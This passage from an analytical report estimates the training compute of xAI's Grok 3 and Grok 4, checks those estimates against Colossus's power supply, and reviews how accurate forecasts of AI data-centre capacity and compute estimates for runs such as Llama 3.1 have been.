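Musk later announced that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", Shilov reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Shilov inferred from the timing that xAI had used the 100,000 H100s at Colossus and described the expansion to 200,000 as still to come. Teslarati (2025), a news site that covers Musk's companies, reported from the February launch livestream that pretraining had finished in early January.

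If the run began on 2 September and ended around 5 January, it lasted 125 days, or slightly more than four months. A later start is likely, because new clusters usually need debugging, and Buntz mentions mismatched firmware and cable problems at Colossus. The table uses the same rate as before, 1e21 FLOP per H100-month, which assumes BF16 and 40% utilisation.

| Hardware and time | H100-months | Training compute | What it requires |
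|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for three months | 300,000 | 3e26 FLOP | A start in early October |
| 100,000 chips for four months | 400,000 | 4e26 FLOP | A start almost as soon as the cluster was online |
| 100,000 chips for three months, then 200,000 for one | 500,000 | 5e26 FLOP | The same early start, and a second half that joined the run in early December |

Moving onto the second half of the cluster would have added 25% to the compute of a four-month run. Utilisation has an equally large effect. The four-month run that stayed on 100,000 chips would have used 3e26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 5e26 at 50%, the same range as the three cases. Even with an exact figure for Grok 3's compute, outsiders could therefore not tell whether xAI had staged the run unless xAI also disclosed the utilisation.

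xAI could also have used the new chips to finish earlier. A run that needed 400,000 H100-months and doubled its hardware after three months would have finished in three and a half months instead of four. Saving two weeks may not have been worth the risk of moving the company's most important run onto chips it had only just installed.

### Why the published estimates differ

Epoch AI gives 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.0e25 for Grok 2 in its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. It bases these figures on training time, available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. The Epoch AI table of run lengths discussed earlier has a lower figure for Grok 3, 3.5e26 FLOP over 90 days.

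Neither figure requires the second half of Colossus. On 100,000 H100s in BF16, the higher figure would take 125 days at 43% utilisation, and the lower would take 90 days at 45%. Both utilisation rates are within the usual range.

Nesov estimates about 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and argues that its pretraining used no more than 100,000 chips. His first argument is that even if xAI had started building the second half of the cluster immediately, it could not have finished before early December, which left too little time before pretraining ended. This is a good argument against a run that used 200,000 chips throughout, but it doesn't rule out a final month on the larger cluster.

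Nesov's other argument compares Grok 3 with Grok 2. An xAI chart showed Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4 in training compute, which suggests about 3e25 FLOP. At the launch, a member of the xAI team said Grok 3 had used 10 times as much compute as Grok 2, which gives Nesov's estimate of 3e26 FLOP. Musk said 15 times, which gives 4.5e26, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. Nesov thinks Musk may have been comparing numbers of chips, because Musk also said that xAI had trained Grok 2 on fewer than 8,000 GPUs.

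Some of the reporting supports Nesov. Musk's post about the end of pretraining used the factor of 10 and referred explicitly to compute. Buntz presents both ratios as comparisons between Colossus and xAI's previous supercomputer, not between the two models. However, Hetzner reports that Grok 2 used around 15,000 H100s. If so, the first half of Colossus had less than seven times as many chips.

The factor of 15 might instead include reinforcement learning, since xAI had about six weeks between the end of pretraining and the launch. The difference between 10 and 15 times Grok 2's compute is 1.5e26 FLOP. Using that much compute in six weeks would have required all 200,000 chips to run at about 21% of their peak, slightly above the 5 to 20% that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

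Buntz also gives a figure of about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, citing Wikipedia. At 40% utilisation in BF16, this comes to 2.9e26 FLOP, close to Nesov's estimate. Reaching 4.6e26 FLOP in the same number of GPU-hours would require 65% utilisation, which is implausible for a cluster that had just opened. But the 200 million figure may be an outsider's calculation, so it adds little evidence.

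The lower estimate seems somewhat better supported for pretraining alone, but both could be off by more than the difference between them. If xAI trained in FP8, every figure in the table would double. Nesov thinks FP8 training is possible, but that the factor of 10 is weak evidence for 3e26 over 6e26. All of these estimates for Grok 3 are above 1e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the first model in its dataset to pass that level.

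xAI's launch statements and its page about Colossus don't say that pretraining moved onto the new chips. They describe Grok 3 as a product of Colossus and Colossus as a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which was true by the launch, six weeks after pretraining ended. The company calls those GPUs a single interconnected cluster, so the network would presumably have allowed the move. But xAI could equally have given the second half to reinforcement learning or to serving users. By the test for staging in the previous section, an expanded run is possible, but nothing xAI has said makes it more likely than a run that stayed on the first half.

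### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when it had the whole cluster. Someone who knew only the size of the site might expect pretraining to have doubled. According to Nesov, however, the opening slide of xAI's livestream showed equal amounts of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4. The two models also had the same prices, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so he suspects that xAI built both on the same pretrained model. If it did, adding the training compute of the two models would count that pretraining twice.

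The increase was in reinforcement learning. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, in The Information, xAI said it had used 10 times as much compute for this phase as it had for Grok 3. Musk claimed that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World. He seems to have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining, from Grok 2 to Grok 3, by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Total compute would have grown a hundredfold only if both phases had grown tenfold at each step.

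Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, only 17 times its figure for Grok 2. In a separate analysis, it estimates that Grok 4 required 246 million H100-hours. It extrapolated from what was known about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. In BF16, performing 5e26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours requires 57% utilisation, which would be high even for pretraining and much too high for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would yield 3.5e26 FLOP. Using FP8 would resolve the conflict by lowering the required utilisation to 29%.

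The total number of GPU-hours may also be too low. If Grok 4's pretraining took the 200 million GPU-hours reported for Grok 3, only 46 million would remain for reinforcement learning, which is less than ten days of running 200,000 chips. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Nesov suggests that reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as pretraining but far fewer operations. If each phase took 200 million H100-hours, with 40% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, the total would be 400 million H100-hours, over 60% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The same run would take only 3.6e26 FLOP, which is less than the published figure. An estimator therefore has to decide whether to estimate chip time or total operations.

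### Checking Grok 4 against the site's power

Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity used for Grok 4 is easy to reproduce:

energy = 246 million H100-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

The 0.7 kilowatts is the maximum power of the type of H100 that Epoch AI assumes xAI used. The factor of 2.03 adds the power for the rest of the servers and the network, and 1.2 is the PUE. The factor of 0.75 is included because training draws about three-quarters of peak power on average. Epoch AI gives the result as 310 GWh.

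With the same factors, each H100 accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts of facility power at peak and 1.28 kilowatts on average. The table compares these estimates with published figures for Colossus.

| | First half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Average facility power, calculated | 128 MW | 256 MW |
| Peak facility power, calculated | 171 MW | 341 MW |
| Published site power | 150 MW | 250 to 300 MW |

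The 150 megawatts that Hetzner reported is the local utility's estimate of what the first half would use. Buntz cites Musk's figure of 250 megawatts for both halves together, and Epoch AI gives 280. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the highest figure, about 300 megawatts, which also covers some 30,000 GB200s that xAI added later.

The averages fit these figures better than the peaks do. Epoch AI's 280 megawatts equals 200,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 2, so it probably excludes cooling. With a PUE of 1.2, it would be 336 megawatts, close to the calculated peak. The 300 megawatts is harder to match. At 2 kilowatts each, the GB200s would take 60 megawatts, leaving only 1.2 kilowatts for each of the older chips. Either the 300 megawatts also excludes cooling, or Epoch AI's factors are somewhat too high for this site.

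Colossus would take about 53 days to use 315 GWh at a steady 250 megawatts, or 88 days at 150 megawatts. xAI had at least four and a half months with the full cluster before it released Grok 4, so the site could have supplied the energy. Epoch AI thinks mobile gas turbines provided most of the power during Grok 4's training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 240 megawatts of rented turbines at the site.

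This check can't confirm the 246 million H100-hours, because the energy figure is calculated from them, and twice as many hours would also have fitted within the available time. The check can catch a much larger error, though. A literal 100 times Grok 2's compute would be 3e27 FLOP, or about 2.1 billion H100-hours in BF16 at 40% utilisation. That would use roughly 2,700 GWh, or 15 months of electricity at 250 megawatts, but Grok 4 came out only ten months after the first chips were online. FP8 would halve the time, but reinforcement learning's low utilisation would probably cancel the saving.

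Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, $490 million, depends on the same number of chip-hours. One method multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. The other adds the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' purchase price that the run used up, and gives the same result. At the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes, 310 GWh would cost $25 million to $62 million, so most of the $490 million is the cost of the hardware. Because both methods use the same number of chip-hours, their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours.

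### Colossus 2 and the later models

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, was running at 1 gigawatt and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. The Epoch AI image described earlier showed only 350 megawatts of cooling.

The site was supposed to train Grok 5, which xAI had planned to launch by the end of 2025. R&D World reported that training was delayed and relayed rumours of a model with 6 trillion parameters, trained on more than 200,000 GPUs drawing about a gigawatt. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 Blackwell GPUs would need only 400 megawatts, so the rumoured chip count and power draw are consistent only if the true count was far higher than 200,000.

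On 8 April 2026 Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. The personal blog post *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026) lists them as an image and video model, two versions of Grok with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. If seven models share the site, neither its total capacity nor its growth can be assigned to a single run. When a new part of the site opens, xAI can start another model there instead of enlarging an existing run.

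Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a company blog post, relays Musk's statement of 25 May that a smaller model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training. If it was one of the two on the April list, it trained for at least the 47 days between the announcements. With 350 megawatts of cooling, the site could have run about 175,000 GB200s, which could perform roughly 7e26 FLOP in BF16 in that time. This figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the model's compute, because all seven models shared this capacity and this one may have started training long before April.

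Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX, which now includes xAI, described Grok 5 in May as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". SpaceX also disclosed that Anthropic would rent capacity at both Memphis sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity increased. At $2 per H100-hour, the full fee would pay for about 860,000 H100-equivalents. This is only a rough guide, because large customers rarely pay the public rental price, but it suggests that Anthropic would take a large share of the two sites. From May 2026, an estimate of xAI's training compute that includes all the chips in Memphis would be too high.

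In July Musk said the initial training of a model with 2 trillion parameters would finish by the end of the month, according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). The April list had no model of that size. If the list was complete and the run finished on time, the initial training took less than four months. This puts an upper limit on the length of the run, but we would also need the number of chips to put one on its compute.

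## How accurate these estimates have been

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would probably reach 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. All five were late or fell short. The forecast can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's current database, which ranks sites by IT power, a lower figure than facility power. In early September 2026 the largest IT figure was 946 megawatts, for Colossus 2, but two sites had probably reached 1 gigawatt of facility power.

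### Five gigawatt forecasts

This table converts IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's default ratios, 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2. It gives a range for the Microsoft and Meta sites, where either ratio could apply, and uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 megawatts per building for Abilene.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power in the later record | Facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
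| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW on 23 March 2026 | 1,090 MW | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW on 15 June 2026 | 1,320 MW | About 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW on 14 June 2026 | 760–890 MW | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW on 30 November 2026 | 810–950 MW | Now expected between January and July 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW on 1 November 2026 | 1,180 MW | 3 to 4 months late |

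Fayetteville, Georgia, was a borderline case in the forecast and turned out too small to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* counts four buildings there, the last two of which opened in June, and projects no further growth. Cooling and losses would have to add 57% to the IT power for the site to reach a gigawatt. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

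The longest delay was at Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio. Meta put much of the equipment in weatherproof tents, which went up quickly, but the gas power plants to supply them took longer. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes an infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 that showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents beside one plant. Turbines with 69% of that plant's capacity were running, which fits with four of the six tents operating. Further north, twelve tents looked complete but had no power plant connected.

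A mid-2026 version of Epoch AI's database listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May. Epoch AI later reduced that figure to 419,000, so the earlier estimate of the site's existing capacity was 81% too high.

Forecasts may be more accurate for buildings that are nearly finished. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to open in March 2026, and its database shows that phase operating by 16 April. The expected completion of the whole campus has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. However, even a forecast made only two or three months ahead was wrong for New Carlisle, which was two months late.

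Epoch AI fills gaps in both its forecasts and the later record with the same rules of thumb, so the record is not an independent check on the forecasts. For example, it estimated the date of New Carlisle's March expansion from how long earlier buildings had taken. The database's figure for Prometheus rose from no more than 473 megawatts to 676 between 27 and 30 November 2026, just as Epoch AI reached a date it had projected in early October. The rise may therefore reflect that forecast and not a new observation. The true delays could be longer than those in the table, and at Abilene they probably are, since Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November.

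### Estimates of size

Epoch AI has estimated the size of sites more accurately than their opening dates. In the 2025 forecast, it expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At the end of November 2026, its database ranked the site first, with 1.475 million.

SpaceX's stock-market filing provides a better test because it gives the company's own figures for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts for the first cluster. Epoch AI interprets the 210 megawatts as covering only the GPU servers, and adds other equipment to reach 239 megawatts of IT power. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 200 megawatts, from counting chillers, was about 16% below that, well within the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects for most sites.

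By June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power equipment about 900. The filing's chip counts imply 946. This agreement is weaker evidence, though, because that total includes a last group of 220,000 chips, which the filing described as the "next phase of expansion", and Epoch AI used the same cooling and power equipment to infer that xAI had installed them by mid-June.

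A good estimate of power can still lead to a poor estimate of compute if the analyst assumes the wrong chips. In early November 2026, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, but lowered its power estimate only slightly, from 199 to 197 megawatts, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI had assumed that the site used only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and now thinks it uses a mixture that includes many Nvidia H20s.

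### Two runs with known compute

Meta disclosed that it used 3.8e25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024. An outsider who knew only that Meta had clusters of a little over 24,000 H100s could have assumed that one full cluster ran for three months at 40% utilisation. That would give an estimate of about 7.7e25 FLOP, twice the disclosed figure.

The largest error is in the number of chips, which is too high by a factor of 1.5. Meta's run used at most 16,384 GPUs, and one stage used only 8,192. Meta did not say how long that stage lasted. If it covered the first 2.87 trillion tokens, before Meta adopted its final batch size, it would have taken 23 days at the speeds Meta measured, and the rest of the run would have taken 55. Counting 16,384 GPUs for all 78 days would then overstate the compute by about 17%.

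The whole run took 89 days, which leaves 11 days for interruptions and other lost time. The outsider's three months includes that lost time and is slightly longer than 89 days, so it also overestimates the working time, by 17%. The smaller stage probably continued beyond 2.87 trillion tokens, because Meta also lists 8,192 GPUs with the final batch size. If it did, more of the error comes from staging and less from lost time.

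Apertus, the Swiss model from 2025, is a second test because its developers doubled the hardware partway through. Based on its parameter and token counts, its 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3e24 FLOP. At the speed the team measured, that much computation takes 5.8 million GPU-hours. An outsider who knew only that the run had used 4,096 GPUs and lasted three months would estimate 1.3e25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation, since these GPUs have about the same peak speed as H100s. This is again twice the true figure, but for different reasons.

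| Reason for the error | Llama 3.1-405B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster was larger than the run | × 1.5 | None |
| The run started on fewer chips | × 1.17 | × 1.29 |
| Some of the three months was not training time | × 1.17 | × 1.20 |
| Utilisation was not 40% | × 0.97 | × 1.30 |
| Combined | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |

The Apertus column assumes, as before, that the run moved from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. If the outsider had also known the GPU-hours, the estimate would have fallen to 8.2e24 FLOP. This would have been only 30% too high, because the GPU-hours account for the smaller first stage and the lost time.

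An error of a factor of two is within the range calculated earlier for GPT-4.5, which was a factor of 2.8 in either direction. But nearly all the errors in these two tests made the estimates too high, because the outsider assumed that the largest known number of chips had worked for the whole period, and any departure from that could only reduce the total. Two runs are too few to justify halving every such estimate, and estimates for runs that use several sites can be too low instead. The tests do suggest treating an estimate based on a full cluster and round dates as a high one.

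### Late equipment

Estimators who count a building as full when it looks complete will usually overestimate its compute. The building may still lack racks, as in Abilene's third and fourth buildings, or power plants, as at Prometheus. Signs that a building is unfinished include delivery totals too small to fill it, construction vehicles that stay after the roof is on, and cold vents in an infrared image.

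Suppose every block in the four-block example starts work a month later than it appears to. By month 9 the staged run has completed 20 block-months, so an estimate of 24 is 20% too high. A run that waits for the fourth block has completed only 8, so an estimate of 12 is 50% too high. A uniform delay causes a smaller percentage error for the staged run, but the estimator has to find four opening dates instead of one. If only some of those dates are wrong, the estimate can also show the run expanding in the wrong month.

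Waiting for proof can make estimates too low. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, but Epoch AI did not raise its count from four until 28 October. For almost seven weeks, its database understated the site's capacity by a third. Someone using it to check whether a training run could have expanded in September would have found no new buildings.

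### Idle and faulty chips

Faults and maintenance also make estimates too high, because some installed chips may not be working. The effect appears as lost days, as in the Llama run, or as a site drawing well below its power capacity. Epoch AI's figure of 60 to 80% for average power draw partly reflects such idle time. But multiplying a run's compute by that share could make the estimate too low, because some published utilisation figures already include interruptions, and idle chips elsewhere on a site may have nothing to do with the run.

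A staged run adds new hardware several times, and new hardware tends to have more faults. If each block in the example lost a fifth of its first month, the staged run would lose 0.8 of its 24 block-months. The run that waited would lose 0.2 of its 12, assuming the first three blocks had already had their early faults while doing other work. The loss is small in both cases, unless a fault in the new block stops the older ones too.

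### Several companies on one site

The company that owns a site may not be the one training there. Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX covers all of the first Colossus site, about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Counting that compute as xAI's after the handover would overestimate xAI's total and underestimate Anthropic's.

Satellite images cannot reveal this kind of error, because the building looks the same whoever uses it. It is usually discovered through contracts and company filings, but Epoch AI notes that many such arrangements are secret.

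A new tenant can make a site look as if it is hosting a staged run. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 grew from 490 to 946 megawatts of IT power between April and June 2026. The new capacity could have been for expanding one of xAI's runs, or it could have gone to Anthropic, which was due to start using the site in June.

### Training at other sites

An estimate is too low if it leaves out a site whose chips the run used. The clearest evidence that a run used several sites is a statement from the developer, such as Tootoonchian's remark that GPT-4.5 needed several clusters. A fast network between sites shows only that such a run is possible. For example, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's Fairwater network includes data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart.

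Those two sites show how an outsider could miss a staged run altogether. The Atlanta site stayed at 388,000 H100-equivalents from October 2025 until June 2026. The Wisconsin site opened by mid-April with another 446,000. A run in Atlanta could have expanded to Wisconsin that month, more than doubling its hardware, with no visible change in Atlanta. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI or Microsoft did this.

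Some sites are missing from public databases. The mid-2026 version of Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI as a user of four sites that were working at the end of 2025: Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta, Goodyear and another Microsoft site, Project Osmium. Together they had about 980,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total capacity at the time at 1.74 million. Even if OpenAI had all four sites to itself, about 44% of its capacity was elsewhere, either at unlisted sites or at listed ones that Epoch AI had not linked to OpenAI.

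A gap like this suggests that estimates based on known sites may be too low, but it does not show how large any run was. OpenAI could have used the other chips to serve its users. It could also have trained a model entirely at an unlisted site, in which case an outsider who assigned that run to Abilene could overestimate or underestimate its compute.

### Plans reported as working capacity

The largest overestimates come from treating a planned campus as a finished one. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025, but also said that seven of 30 planned buildings had opened and that the site would eventually have 2.2 gigawatts of power. By Epoch AI's figures, those seven buildings had about 480 megawatts of facility power, so using 2.2 gigawatts would overstate the working site's power by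 a factor of 4.6.

The error shrinks as more of the planned capacity is built. At New Carlisle it would have fallen to a factor of 2.0 by late March 2026 and 1.8 by late October. For a staged run, a planned figure is therefore most exaggerated in the first months, and it doesn't reflect the expansion because it stays constant.

Trade reports can also attach a figure to the wrong site. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported in September that Abilene was operational and could deliver 5.5 gigawatts. This was probably a total for several Stargate sites, since Abilene's planned total was 1.2 gigawatts. Only one building had opened there by the end of that month, with about 147 megawatts. A figure may belong to another site or to several sites if it is far above the total in the site's permits or matches the total for a whole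 programme.

Some planned capacity never reaches the company that announced it. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Anyone still using the old plan would credit OpenAI with buildings meant for Microsoft, and might expect a training run at Abilene to expand into them.
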